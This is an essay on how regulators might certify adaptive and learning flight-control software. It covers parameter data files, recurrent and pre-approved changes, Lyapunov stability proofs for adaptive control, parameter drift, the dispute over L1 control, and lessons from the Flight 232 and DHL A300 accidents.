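Some manufacturers fill in these files after certification. *Parameter Data Items Clarifications* (2020), from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, gives the example of a level A engine controller with a pressure sensor whose errors could make the engine flame out. Each sensor needs its own calibration table, and there could be thousands of different tables, so the manufacturer can't prepare them all for approval. At certification, it fixes the table's size and permitted range of values, and tests the software with one or more sample tables. The factory later measures each sensor, loads its table and checks it in the product's acceptance test. Flight-control systems have similar files for rigging data, which can differ between aircraft. The forum notes that an error in those data could affect safety even when every value is within its valid range.

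These precedents are the best argument for approving learned gains in advance, because they show that two aircraft of the same type can have different safety-related numbers without a new design approval for each. If the original approval defined the roll gain as a value to set for each aircraft, and specified how to calculate and check it, a manufacturer could argue that changing it from 0.5 to 0.6 only completes the approved design.

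The arrangement has to be in place from the start. The Forum for Aeronautical Software contrasts the calibration tables with a file that defines the messages on a data bus. Developers complete that file before certification, so any later change requires an impact analysis, re-verification and recertification. EASA's guidance offers only partial relief for a gain that was fixed at approval. A change to level A or B code is normally major, except when it only varies a parameter within a range already verified. The separate test, based on what happens if the function fails, still applies, so a new roll gain could still be major even within its verified range.

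A learned gain is also harder to check than a calibration table. The factory can expose the pressure sensor to a known pressure and check the corrected reading. No instrument can measure the correct roll gain, so the manufacturer would have to define "correct" by results, for example that the aircraft keeps a 6-decibel margin and reaches the commanded bank angle within a set time in every test condition. It would also need to trust the software that calculates the gain. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, if a tool fills in the file and nobody verifies the result against the two objectives, the manufacturer has to qualify the tool.

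Adapting several gains makes the problem worse. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2003), an order replaced in 2018, covered adjustable values called trims in software that airlines may modify themselves. The FAA warned that testing each trim through its range was generally not enough, because the trims might be unsafe in combination. Where several trims could affect safety, it generally required sets of values that the applicant had verified together.

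The order is no longer in force, but its reasoning still holds and suggests a modest form of advance approval. A manufacturer could verify, say, 20 complete sets of gains and let the recorded data determine which set an aircraft receives. Testing each set in 1,000 conditions would take 20,000 simulations, or under six hours on one computer. This resembles gain scheduling, except that data recorded in service, rather than airspeed or altitude, determines the gains.

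An airline can change user-modifiable software within set constraints without going back to the authority, but only because that software must not affect safety. Under the 2003 order, software lost this status if a modification affected safety margins, operational capabilities or crew workload. The Forum for Aeronautical Software applies much the same test to parameter data under DO-178C, and a gain that governs how an airliner rolls would fail it.

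### Recurrent certification

The FAA suggested recurrent certification for learning AI but left open how it would work. Much would depend on whether inspectors assessed changes before or after the controller began using them. If the controller applied changes as it learned and inspectors examined the aircraft once a month, passengers would fly for up to a month on parameters that nobody had assessed. The inspection could catch slow deterioration, but it might come weeks too late for a dangerous change made on the second day. If the controller instead stored its proposed changes and used them only after they passed inspection, the scheme would amount to re-approving each change on the ground at fixed intervals. Passengers would not fly on unassessed parameters, but the controller could no longer adapt in flight.

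### Pre-determined changes under the EU AI Act

Medical regulators have gone further towards approving changes in advance. *Market access of continuous learning AI systems in medicine* (Prinz, Schreitmüller and Handorn, 2023) describes a draft scheme from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The manufacturer submits a plan that sets out the intended changes, how it will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, later changes within it need no new approval.

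The EU's AI Act has a similar provision. Under Article 43(4), a provider that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system must put it through a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. For a system that keeps learning in service, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. Prinz and colleagues quote the provision from the draft Act, and the version adopted in 2024 kept it.

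However, Article 43(4) does not apply directly to aircraft. Under Article 2(2), only a few parts of the Act apply to high-risk AI in products covered by certain existing laws, including the EU's civil aviation regulation, and Article 43 is not one of them. Article 108 does apply. It amends the aviation regulation so that, when the European Commission makes certain rules about AI safety components, it must take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which include risk management, record-keeping and robustness. Article 43(4), which covers pre-determined changes, is in Section 5, so Article 108 does not bring it into aviation law either. The EU could add a similar provision to its aviation rules, but the Act does not require it to.

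For the roll gain, such a plan might allow values from 0.45 to 0.6, require data from at least 20 aircraft, and accept a new value only if it passes a fixed set of tests. The authority would still have to be satisfied that those tests would catch every unsafe value, which again requires proofs about the whole range. The medical precedent is also weaker than it looks, because the software in Prinz and colleagues' example recommends brain scans for a radiologist to review, alongside the hospital's normal procedure, while a roll gain moves the ailerons directly.

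### Divergent aircraft and misleading data

Giving every aircraft its own gains brings back the problem of a divergent fleet. Forty aircraft with quarterly updates would need 160 files a year. The calibration tables show that manufacturers can manage such differences if they keep good records. Each file also stays fixed between updates, so an investigator can retrieve the exact gains in use at the time of an accident.

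The manufacturer could instead pool the data and issue one version to the whole fleet, reducing 160 files to four. But the average may not suit any of the aircraft. If half carry pods and need 0.6, and the rest need 0.5, a pooled value of 0.55 leaves every aircraft about 0.8 decibels from its best setting. It would be better to approve two files and choose between them based on whether the pods are fitted.

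Data from a single aircraft can also be misleading. If a faulty sensor on an aircraft without pods reports only 83 per cent of the true rolling motion, the recordings will look like those of an aircraft with pods, and the adaptive law may calculate a gain of 0.6 for an airframe that needs 0.5. A controller that learns in flight could apply that gain immediately. On the ground, engineers can see that this aircraft's data differ from those of the other 39 in the fleet and have someone check the sensor.

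Small updates can add up to a large one. Ten successive increases of 5 per cent raise a gain by 63 per cent, even if each looks harmless. US rules offer some protection, because the FAA considers previous relevant changes when it decides whether a new one is significant. Under the eCFR text, a change is automatically significant if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold, and the manufacturer may then have to meet the latest requirements.

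Engineers have more difficulty with what the recordings leave out. The fleet flew with a gain of 0.5, so engineers can only predict its behaviour at 0.6 from a model until someone tests it. Airliners also spend most of their time in smooth, gentle flight, so ten thousand hours of recordings may contain very few steep turns at low speed and no flights with half an aileron missing. Retraining on such data will mainly improve the controller in the conditions the fleet meets most often.

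## The case for certifying the learning rule

Supporters of certifying the learning rule want the authority to approve the adaptive law, its constants and the range allowed for the controller's parameters. Engineers set all of these before approval, so they can go into a certification file. The law stays the same in flight while the parameters change. No authority can approve each change as it happens, and a ground procedure is too slow to respond to sudden damage.

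Certifying the learning rule would rely mainly on a mathematical proof instead of flight hours or a grid of simulations, because a few lines of algebra can cover infinitely many values.

### How the proof works

Most of these proofs concern model reference adaptive control (MRAC), the direct method in which the controller compares the aircraft with a reference model. A much simplified aeroplane is enough to show one. Let x be its roll rate in arbitrary units, u the effect of the ailerons, and d a constant push that nobody has measured, perhaps from a bent flap. A prime stands for rate of change:

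x′ = u + d

For a pilot's command r, the reference model is:

xₘ′ = −xₘ + r

If the designers knew d, they could set u = −x + r − d, and the aeroplane would behave exactly like the model. The adaptive controller uses an estimate, d̂, and corrects it in flight:

u = −x + r − d̂

d̂′ = g(x − xₘ)

When the aeroplane rolls faster than the model, the estimate rises and the controller opposes the roll more strongly. The constant g, called the adaptation gain, sets how fast the controller learns.

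Write e for the tracking error, x − xₘ, and p for the error in the estimate, d̂ − d. Subtracting the model from the aeroplane gives e′ = −e − p, and because d is constant, p′ = ge. Now take the quantity

V = e²/2 + p²/(2g)

Engineers chose the adaptive law so that the pe terms cancel in the rate of change of V, which is e(−e − p) + pe = −e². V therefore never increases, and because it is a sum of squares, its starting value limits the size of both errors. This holds for any d and any command. A further step in the proof shows that e tends to zero. V is a Lyapunov function, a type of function engineers use to prove stability without solving the equations of motion.

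The method also works when the unknown multiplies the state x instead of being added to it. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) starts from x′ = ax + u, where *a* is unknown. The controller applies u = θx + r and adapts the gain θ. Without limits on θ, the law is θ′ = −γxe, where γ is the adaptation gain, and a similar V never increases. Computers can check arguments of this kind. Rushby reports that his colleague Ashish Tiwari mechanically verified properties of an indirect MRAC scheme using Lyapunov functions.

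The proof for the example assumes that d is constant, the sensor is perfect, the ailerons respond instantly and without limit, and x′ = u + d fully describes the aeroplane. For a broader family of direct adaptive controllers, the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) lists three things the designer must know: the delay, an upper limit on the complexity of the equations, and the direction in which the control acts. It calls this the ideal case and cites published examples, from 1979 onwards, in which unmodelled dynamics or particular disturbances made such controllers unstable.

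### What fast learning costs

If d jumps from 0.5 to 2 after the controller has settled, the tracking error peaks at 0.82 with g = 1 but at only 0.14 with g = 100, before it dies away. The proof sets no upper limit on g, because V falls at the rate e² whatever g is.

In practice, delay limits g. Sensors, computers and actuators all take time, so the ailerons respond to slightly old information. To find how much delay the controller tolerates, engineers follow a signal once round the feedback loop. Here the loop multiplies the signal by (s + g)/s², where s stands for taking a rate of change and 1/s for accumulating over time. At the critical frequency ω, the signal returns at its original size, so ω⁴ = ω² + g². The phase margin, which is the extra phase lag the loop can take at that frequency before it becomes unstable, is arctan(ω/g) radians. Dividing this by ω gives the longest tolerable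 delay in seconds.

With learning off, g is 0, ω is 1 and the controller tolerates 1.57 seconds of delay. At g = 1, ω rises to 1.27 and the tolerance falls to about 0.71 seconds. At g = 100, ω is 10 and the tolerance is about 0.010 seconds. A flight computer that runs 50 times a second takes 0.020 seconds per cycle, so a delay of one cycle would destabilise this last controller, even though the Lyapunov argument proved it stable. This illustrates Nguyen's complaint that standard Lyapunov theory cannot predict how close a system is to instability.

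In *Design and Analysis of a Novel L1 Adaptive Control Architecture*, Cao and Hovakimyan analysed a closely related example in which the aircraft is unstable without control. They also found that the delay an MRAC controller can tolerate shrinks towards zero as the adaptation gain grows.

If the engineers freeze the estimate d̂ at 0.5, the loop becomes 1/s again and once more tolerates 1.57 seconds of delay. But when d rises to 2, the tracking error obeys e′ = −e + 1.5, so it settles at 1.5. An authority that approved the learning rule would have to approve a specific g between these extremes and state how much delay it allows for.

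The calculation is this easy because the loop in the example is linear. *Comparison of architectures and robustness of model reference adaptive controllers* (2014) points out that the whole loop is linear if a controller adapts only to a disturbance at its input, and that "adaptive" may not be the right word for such a controller. If the adapted parameter multiplies the motion, the loop is nonlinear and this formula no longer gives the delay tolerance.

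### How parameters drift

Nonlinear laws also suffer from drift. Take the law of Hussain and colleagues with γ = 1, a = 0 and the command at zero, so that the controller only has to hold x at zero, and add a steady disturbance of 1:

x′ = θx + 1

θ′ = −x²

A square is never negative, so θ can only fall and the feedback can only get stronger. In still air x would die away and θ would stop changing, but the disturbance keeps x from dying away completely, so θ never stops falling. If θ starts at −1, it reaches about −22 after an hour and −48 after ten hours. The delay the loop would tolerate with θ held fixed at each of these values falls from 1.57 seconds to 0.07 and then 0.03. The error in x keeps shrinking, so anyone watching only the tracking would think the controller was improving.

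*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) explains drift as a wind-up effect. The adaptive law accumulates error over time, and under a lasting disturbance it never stops accumulating.

The best-known failure of this kind is the Rohrs counterexample, which Charles Rohrs and three colleagues published in full in 1985. Hussain and colleagues simulated it. The designers assume a simple, stable system with one lag, but the real system also has a fast, well-damped lag, like one an actuator might add. At 16.1 radians per second (about 2.6 cycles per second), the combined lags delay the response by half a cycle, so feedback meant to oppose the motion reinforces it.

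For the system the designers had in mind, the ideal θ is −1. Hussain and colleagues applied a command that oscillated at 16.1 radians per second around a small constant value. Without limits on θ, every signal became unstable. When they confined θ to between −16.7 and 16.7, it took 1,377 seconds (about 23 minutes) to drift to the edge of its range, so a 20-minute test would have ended before it got there. θ then stayed at the edge, and all the signals remained bounded.

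### Keeping parameters in place

The simplest remedy is a dead zone, the threshold that Wilkinson and colleagues recommend for smooth cruise. In the drift example, a threshold of 0.2 stops the learning once θ reaches −5, because the disturbance can then push x no further than 0.2. But a disturbance twice as strong would restart the learning and drive θ to −10. Designers therefore need to know the worst disturbance in advance, and they must accept errors below the threshold.

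Sigma modification adds a leak, a term that always pulls the parameter back towards a chosen value. With θ′ = −x² − 0.1θ, the parameter in the drift example settles at about −2.2 instead of falling forever. The SLS law has a similar leak, which pulls its multiplier back towards 1. A leak also causes a permanent error. If the law in the first example becomes d̂′ = g(e − 0.1d̂), the estimate always settles slightly short of the true value. With d = 2, the remaining error is 0.18.

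Projection confines a parameter to its range. In the version that Hussain and colleagues use, the law works normally in an inner range, slows down near the edge and stops at the outer limit. This suits certification because the proof that θ stays in range does not depend on the aircraft, and a reviewer can check the limit in the code. However, the limit can also prevent full correction. If the range for d̂ in the first example ends at 1 and d rises to 2, an error of 1 remains.

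An aircraft can become unstable even while the parameter stays in range. The theorem of Hussain and colleagues covers only unmodelled dynamics for which the system would be stable with θ fixed at the outer limit, so the designers have to know something about the dynamics they left out of the model. In the Rohrs example, the system becomes unstable if θ is fixed beyond about −17.03. A limit of 16.7 satisfies the theorem, but a further 2 per cent of gain at that limit would make the system unstable. This margin is about 0.17 decibels, compared with the 6 decibels in the SLS guidelines. A limit of about 8.5 would leave 6 decibels. An authority would have to ask for the margin at the edge of the range as well as the proof that the signals are bounded.

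### L1 control and the dispute over it

Xargay, Hovakimyan and colleagues argue in *L1 Adaptive Flight Control System* that conventional adaptive control forces designers to trade off speed of adaptation, performance and robustness. L1 control is meant to remove speed of adaptation from this trade-off. The estimator learns as fast as the computer allows, but a low-pass filter removes rapid changes from its estimate before it reaches the control surfaces. Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues (2011) promote this in *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems* as "guaranteed robustness with fast adaptation". *Stability Margins of L1 Adaptive Controller* presents a proof that raising the adaptation gain in such a controller improves the stability margins, whereas in conventional schemes it reduces them.

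The claim is easy to test on the first example by setting the command to zero and replacing −d̂ in the control with a filtered version, w, so that u = −x + w. The filter obeys w′ = −b(w + d̂), where b is its bandwidth. A larger b lets faster changes through. If the estimator is very fast, d̂ is practically equal to d. The table compares the result with the earlier controllers.

| Controller | Delay tolerated | Peak error when d jumps from 0.5 to 2 | Error that remains |
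|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate frozen at 0.5 | 1.57 s | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| MRAC, g = 1 | 0.71 s | 0.82 | 0 |
| MRAC, g = 100 | 0.010 s | 0.14 | 0 |
| L1, very fast estimator, b = 1 | 0.65 s | 0.55 | 0 |
| L1, very fast estimator, b = 10 | 0.13 s | 0.12 | 0 |

With b = 10, the L1 controller has a slightly smaller peak error than the fast MRAC controller and tolerates about 13 times as much delay. These results support the inventors' claim.

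Critics object that the learning has nothing to do with it. Ortega and Panteley (2014), in *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1-"Adaptive" Control*, give a proof that takes only a few lines for this example. The aeroplane obeys x′ = −x + w + d, so w + d equals x′ + x. Substituting that into the filter equation, with d̂ equal to d, gives

w′ = −b(x′ + x)

The unknown d no longer appears in the equation. Integrating over time gives w as −b times x, minus b times the running total of x. This is a proportional-integral (PI) controller, one of the oldest fixed designs in engineering, and it would produce the same figures as the L1 rows of the table without estimating anything.

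Ortega and Panteley prove the result for a class of linear systems with measurable states. If the signals stay bounded, the L1 controller converges to a PI controller whose gains do not depend on the unknown parameters. If that PI controller cannot stabilise the system, the L1 controller can't either. They also quote a 2011 paper by proponents of L1 control, which states that L1 controllers "approximate an implementable non-adaptive linear controller". In *When is a Parameterized Controller Suitable for Adaptive Control?* (2014), Ortega and Panteley note that conventional MRAC, by contrast, can stabilise some systems that no fixed linear controller can.

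In *L1-Adaptive Control* (2014), Petros Ioannou, Anuradha Annaswamy and five others analyse a simple system with measurable states and conclude that adding the filter to MRAC worsens both performance and robustness. Hovakimyan's group at the University of Illinois published a rebuttal and warned that the paper would mislead researchers.

O'Keeffe, Riverso and colleagues (2018), who use L1 control in power networks, reviewed the dispute from the L1 side in *Voltage Control of DC Islanded Microgrids*. They argue that the 2014 critics put the filter in the wrong place and so analysed a different controller. They concede that the filter adds lag, which reduces the delay the loop tolerates. They also say that L1 control shouldn't be expected to beat indirect MRAC where fast adaptation isn't needed. On the PI result, they accept that one class of L1 controllers approaches a fixed linear controller,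 but they see this as an advantage for aerospace because engineers already understand such controllers well.

The critics' algebra is hard to dispute for that class, so a manufacturer could submit the equivalent PI controller for certification and never mention learning. O'Keeffe and colleagues reply that other L1 designs remain nonlinear, including those for aircraft whose control effectiveness is unknown. But guarantees are harder to obtain for those designs. The University of Illinois' *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control* acknowledges that checking the stability condition is not straightforward when a controller can measure only some of the aircraft's motion, and that the performance bounds would be very conservative for some systems. It lists the best choice of filter as an open question.

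Cao and Hovakimyan's stability condition requires the size of the unknown parameters, multiplied by a measure of what the filter blocks, to be less than 1. If the unknown in the example were a gain multiplying x, the condition would allow values up to about 1.4 with b = 1 and 6.5 with b = 10. A wider parameter range therefore needs a wider filter, and in the table a wider filter tolerates less delay. Xargay and colleagues chose filters for a NASA test aircraft that kept at least 0.1 seconds of delay tolerance and 6 decibels of gain margin, and an authority can at least check figures like those.

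### A proposal for a triggered controller

Wilkinson and colleagues worked out what approval of a learning rule might involve for their example controller, which learns in the background and applies what it has learned only after a trigger. They set five safety objectives:

1. During development, engineers show that the adaptive law is stable and converges, and they state the assumptions and limits on which this depends.
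2. In flight, software confirms that stability and convergence still hold.
3. The adaptive part controls the aircraft only when appropriate.
4. Switching the adaptive part on or off does not cause an unsafe jolt.
5. The law does not adapt to noise, or drift away from a good solution when the aircraft's motion carries too little information.

The first objective calls for a Lyapunov proof or an equivalent, and Wilkinson and colleagues suggest L1 control as a design with proven properties. The other objectives cover much of what the proof leaves out. For the fifth, they suggest a dead zone, and also using statistical reasoning to update the parameters only when the aircraft is moving enough to provide useful information.

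They would also require each learned parameter to stay within a known range that engineers can verify. The requirements must set a maximum convergence time, limits on inputs and computing load, and the conditions for switching adaptation on and off. They must also specify how the system recovers if it breaks a limit, for instance by switching to a fallback controller. Wilkinson and colleagues excluded self-modifying programs and genetic algorithms, which search by random mutation and selection, because both looked extremely difficult to model. For digital controllers, they recommended discrete-time models, which treat the computer's cycles as separate steps. The g = 100 controller shows why, since its proof assumed continuous time and one computer cycle was enough to upset the controller.

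Even with a proof, Wilkinson and colleagues wanted the software tested. Testers of ordinary software divide the possible inputs into groups that the program should handle alike and try a few from each. They also measure how much of the program the tests run. Wilkinson and colleagues needed counterparts of both for the learned parameter values, but wrote in 2016 that "Currently, these techniques are not known." For some objectives of DO-178C, they could not determine whether an adaptive controller posed special difficulties. They recommended trying the whole method on a real adaptive system, up to and including flight test.

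Two years later, Nguyen still knew of no analytical or formal method for verifying that parameters converge to the correct values within a given time. He advised using as few adaptive parameters as possible.

Theorists have continued to work on the first objective. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) reports that unmodelled dynamics and limits on the controls lead to guarantees that do not hold from every starting point. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* describes unmodelled dynamics and time delays as equally hard to handle, and considerably harder than bounded disturbances. In some such cases, theorists can still prove that all signals stay bounded by confining the parameters to a bounded set, but these proofs can be too weak to be useful. *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021) notes that the bounds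 in a general solution from 1988 grow very fast with the uncertainty in the parameters, so it guarantees only negligible robustness.

*Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) comes closer to what Wilkinson and colleagues asked for. It covers nonlinear, discrete-time systems with random noise, and it allows the unmodelled part to grow in proportion to the system's own signals, as long as the proportion stays below a threshold. The paper also describes a trade-off with larger neural networks, which may describe the aircraft more accurately and so leave a smaller unmodelled part, but can also lower the threshold. Making the network bigger therefore does not necessarily make the controller safer.

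Better theorems reduce the testing needed, but they do not provide a way to group the learned values or measure how many of them the tests have covered.

### Faults outside the assumptions

Rushby considers certifying an adaptive controller a conceptually standard problem when damage stays within the controller's stated assumptions. When it doesn't, he expects simulations to provide only weak assurance. But supporters want adaptive control mainly for damaged aircraft, and damage is the most likely thing to violate those assumptions.

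The direction of control is a good example. At high speed, a deflected aileron can twist a flexible wing so much that the aircraft rolls the wrong way. If that happens in the first example, the equation becomes x′ = −u + d, and the adaptive law makes the emergency worse even though it works exactly as approved. Any error doubles about every 0.7 seconds with learning off, every 0.43 seconds with g = 1, and every 0.07 seconds with g = 100.

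A control surface can also run out of travel. Suppose damage raises d to 2 but the ailerons can counter no more than 1.5. No adaptive law can hold the aeroplane, because the roll rate grows by at least 0.5 every second. The estimate also keeps climbing, because the error never goes away. If the push later stops, the controller will keep commanding full aileron until the estimate has come back down.

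Engineers can add such faults to the assumptions and look for a stronger proof, but they must foresee each fault, and each addition usually reduces performance or widens the parameter range. Still, with the proof they don't need to know how large a foreseen fault will be, which is an advantage over a table of controller gains stored for particular kinds of damage.

### Stable but hard to fly

A stable aircraft can still be unpleasant or dangerous to fly. In the simulations by Hussain and colleagues, the constant command of 10 produced a limit cycle, an oscillation that repeats indefinitely. The theorem held because every signal stayed bounded, but no pilot would accept an aeroplane that kept oscillating like this.

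The US rules for large aeroplanes describe stability by what happens after a disturbance. Wilkinson and colleagues explain that section 25.181 requires heavy damping of short-period oscillations, which typically means that they shrink to almost nothing within one cycle. If the first example described an aeroplane's short-period motion, the controller with g = 1 would pass, because only about 3 per cent of an oscillation remains after one cycle. With g = 100, about 73 per cent remains, and the oscillation needs more than nine cycles to shrink to 5 per cent. That controller would fail even with no delay, although the same Lyapunov proof applies to both controllers.

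Pilots notice such differences well before an aircraft becomes unstable. Xargay and colleagues tested an L1 controller and a fixed one in a simulator of NASA's small-scale airliner model. The pilot had to reach an 8-degree angle of attack within one second and hold it for two, while the engineers reduced the aircraft's natural stability in steps. Pilots rate handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, from 1 (excellent) to 10 (control will be lost). The normal aircraft handled well with both controllers. With natural stability halved, the fixed controller's rating worsened to 4, and with three-quarters gone it was 5, while the L1 controller stayed in the best band, from 1 to 3. With no natural stability left, the L1 controller oscillated slightly and was rated 4, while the fixed one was rated close to 10.

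The result favours adaptation, but the evidence is limited. The pilot had no practice runs and did not repeat the tasks, the team included the inventors of L1 control, and Xargay and colleagues call the results preliminary. The stability proof could not have predicted the ratings, which came from a person flying the task. An authority that approved a learning rule would need handling evidence as well as a stability proof, and that evidence would have to cover the whole range of values the rule might reach.

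## The case for and against learning only outside the envelope

An adaptive law that runs on every flight needs a proof, tests and handling evidence for every value it might reach. A manufacturer can try to avoid most of that work by using a fixed controller while the aircraft stays inside the certified envelope. Adaptation then takes effect only after damage, a failure or an upset (an extreme attitude or speed that the crew did not intend).

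### The argument for waiting

Engineers have already shown that the fixed controller is good enough inside the envelope, so learning has little to add there. Jacklin (2008), in the NASA paper *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, calls it good practice to use a non-adaptive controller wherever one performs acceptably. Learning can also do harm in steady flight, when the adaptive law may fit sensor noise. Jacklin (2006), in *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, suggests disabling learning when the controller does not need it.

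If a collision tears off half an elevator, the fixed controller's tests no longer match the aircraft the crew has to land. Supporters say that outside the envelope, an adaptive controller therefore only has to offer a better chance than a fixed controller operating in conditions it wasn't tested for, which is a much easier standard to meet than level A. Wilkinson and colleagues write that direct adaptation may be the only way to keep an aircraft stable when it has changed far more than its designers assumed.

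But a fixed controller can keep working after damage invalidates the evidence used to certify it. If it has a 6-decibel margin against loss of gain, a control surface can lose up to half its effect before the aircraft becomes unstable. Damage may also invalidate the evidence for the adaptive controller. Jacklin points out that a Lyapunov proof no longer applies if damage changes the equations it is based on.

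An upset raises a different problem, because the aircraft is intact and may soon be flying normally again. Suppose the ailerons lose most of their effect in a stall, and the adaptive law raises the roll gain from 0.5 to 1.5. When the aircraft regains speed, the gain is three times too high, an error of about 9.5 decibels. The controller therefore needs a rule for when to stop using what it has learned, as well as one for when to start.

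### How often aircraft lose control

Loss of control in flight kills fewer people than it used to. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists 31 fatal accidents to large commercial jets from 2016 to 2025. Six were losses of control, and they caused 428 of the 1,115 deaths on board. Werfelman (2018), also using Boeing's data, reported 14 loss-of-control accidents and 1,129 deaths from 2008 to 2017. The fall is large even though the two periods overlap by two years. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, recorded no loss-of-control accidents in 2025, which had happened only once before, in 2020.

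These figures are only a rough guide to how many accidents adaptation might prevent. They include accidents involving intact aircraft, and Boeing puts accidents that it attributes mainly to a failed component in a separate category. Boeing also leaves out hostile acts and the 2025 crash of Air India Flight 171, which investigators had not yet classified.

Fixed software probably accounts for some of the fall in fatal loss-of-control accidents. The latest generation of jets has flight envelope protection, which stops the pilot's commands from taking the aircraft beyond set limits. According to Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026), the rate of these accidents is 91 per cent lower on these jets than on the previous generation, and they have had none in the last decade. Airbus has an interest in that result, since its own aircraft made 79 per cent of the generation's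 flights in 2025. The newer jets also differ from older ones in ways other than their protection software.

Advocates of adaptation tend to expect loss of control to become more common. In *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws*, Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024) predict that it will as aircraft become more complex and autonomous, unless designers act first. So far, loss-of-control accidents have declined instead, which leaves fewer for an adaptive controller to prevent.

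### Two crews without working controls

On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232, a three-engined DC-10, broke apart during cruise. The failure disabled all three hydraulic systems that powered the flight controls, according to the *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The aircraft started a descending turn to the right, and the captain levelled the wings by reducing thrust on the left engine. An off-duty training pilot then came forward from the cabin to work the two remaining throttles, one in each hand.

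The crew flew like this for most of the 44 minutes between the engine failure and touchdown at Sioux City. In the last 20 seconds, the aircraft averaged 215 knots and descended at 1,620 feet per minute. The right wing dropped just before the aircraft reached the runway. Of the 296 people on board, 111 died in the crash or soon afterwards, and another passenger died 31 days later.

In November 2003, a missile hit a DHL Airbus A300 freighter at about 8,000 feet as it climbed away from Baghdad. FlightGlobal's *Story emerges of how DHL crew controlled stricken A300 to a landing* reports that the left wingtip was on fire and all three hydraulic systems drained, but both engines kept running. The pilots raised the nose by adding thrust, lowered it by reducing thrust, and turned by using more thrust on one side than the other, according to AIN's *DHL crew saves A300B4 after SAM hit takeoff* (2007).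 The captain had reportedly attended a seminar given by Al Haynes, the captain of Flight 232. The three crew members landed back at Baghdad unhurt, according to iiab.live's *2003 Baghdad DHL attempted shootdown incident*, a copy of a Wikipedia article.

The usual kind of adaptive controller, which adjusts how far the control surfaces move, could not have helped either aircraft. Without hydraulic pressure, an aileron stays where it is, whatever the gain. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that a failed actuator can make part of an aircraft's motion uncontrollable, meaning that no available signal can influence it.

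A controller connected to the engines might have helped. Flight 232 stayed in the air long enough for it to learn how the nose and wings responded to each throttle. The DC-10 kept pitching and rolling gently almost until touchdown, and a controller might have damped this motion better than a pilot with a throttle in each hand. But engines take time to change thrust, and the longer the delay, the more slowly a controller has to learn to stay stable. A mistake close to the ground would also have left no height for recovery.

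Learning could not have changed some of the conditions that determined how these landings went. The DC-10's flaps and slats, which extend to let an aircraft fly more slowly, stayed retracted. At Baghdad the trim systems had also failed, and AIN considers it fortunate that the crew had trimmed the A300 for a steep and relatively slow departure when the missile struck. Learning would be more useful after lesser damage, such as a jammed elevator on an aircraft whose other control surfaces still work. These two accidents don't show how often such damage occurs.

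### Triggering too easily or too late

Wilkinson and colleagues want developers of fault detectors to examine both false alarms and missed faults, especially if an alarm triggers an automatic response. Reducing one usually increases the other.

Consider a detector that compares the measured roll rate with a prediction once a second. Suppose that, on a healthy aircraft, the difference exceeds the detector's threshold by chance in one check out of 1,000. If a single exceedance were enough to start adaptation, there would be 3.6 false alarms an hour. If the detector waits for several in a row, and each check is independent of the others, the rate falls very quickly:

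- three in a row: 3,600 × (1/1,000)³ = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ false alarms per hour
- four in a row: 3,600 × (1/1,000)⁴ = 3.6 × 10⁻⁹ false alarms per hour

The checks are not really independent, though. A patch of turbulence can easily last longer than four seconds, and a stuck sensor may fail every check until someone repairs it. A damaged aircraft also may not have time to wait. If a disturbance doubles every two seconds, it is four times as large by the end of the detector's four-second sequence.

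Once the aircraft has left the envelope, the controller has to learn how it behaves there. Konatala and colleagues flew 21 trials of an adaptive controller on a Cessna Citation II, a small business jet, in 2022 and 2023. Each trial began with 20 to 25 seconds of learning, in which the computer moved the control surfaces in a set pattern without correcting for the aircraft's response. A disturbance that doubles every two seconds would grow about a thousandfold in 20 seconds. Five trials failed, and in two of those the controller had learned parameters with the wrong sign. The last 11 trials, flown after the engineers switched to learning continuously during the manoeuvre, all succeeded. The aircraft was undamaged, although some trials changed the position of its flaps or landing gear.

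Background learning would remove the initial wait for parameters, but when damage occurs, those parameters would still describe the healthy aircraft. The controller would then have to identify what has changed, possibly close to a stall, where the movements it needs to learn from could cause a loss of control.

Designers also have little data on damaged aircraft. Jacklin notes that damage can take infinitely many forms and expects simulation to play a large part in certification because some tests would be too dangerous to fly. The manufacturer would then have to show that the simulation accurately represents a badly damaged aircraft. Trials with simulated damage provide some evidence, but engineers choose that damage in advance and can usually switch it off.

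### Handing over to the adaptive controller

The handover between controllers can disturb an aircraft that was barely under control. Suppose the fixed controller commands 2 degrees of aileron and the adaptive one commands 6. An instant switch moves the aileron by 4 degrees as fast as the actuator allows. A two-second fade moves it at 2 degrees per second, but the aircraft meanwhile flies on a mixture of the two controllers. Engineers would need to check that mixture as well as each controller separately.

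Pilots also adapt. If damage halves the aircraft's roll response, a pilot soon learns to move the stick twice as far. If the controller then doubles its gain, the aircraft rolls twice as fast as the pilot wants until the pilot unlearns the habit. The pilot and the controller may each keep correcting for changes the other has already corrected. Wilkinson and colleagues want adaptation to be fast enough to avoid such interactions. Konatala and colleagues left pilots out of the control loop in their trials, so their results do not help with this problem.

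Crews would have almost no real experience of the adaptive mode. The captain of Flight 232 had logged nearly 30,000 hours with United. If adaptation were needed once in 10 million flight hours, a pilot with that many hours would have about a 1 in 333 chance of ever encountering it. Crews would have to train in simulators, using models of damage that may not resemble real damage.

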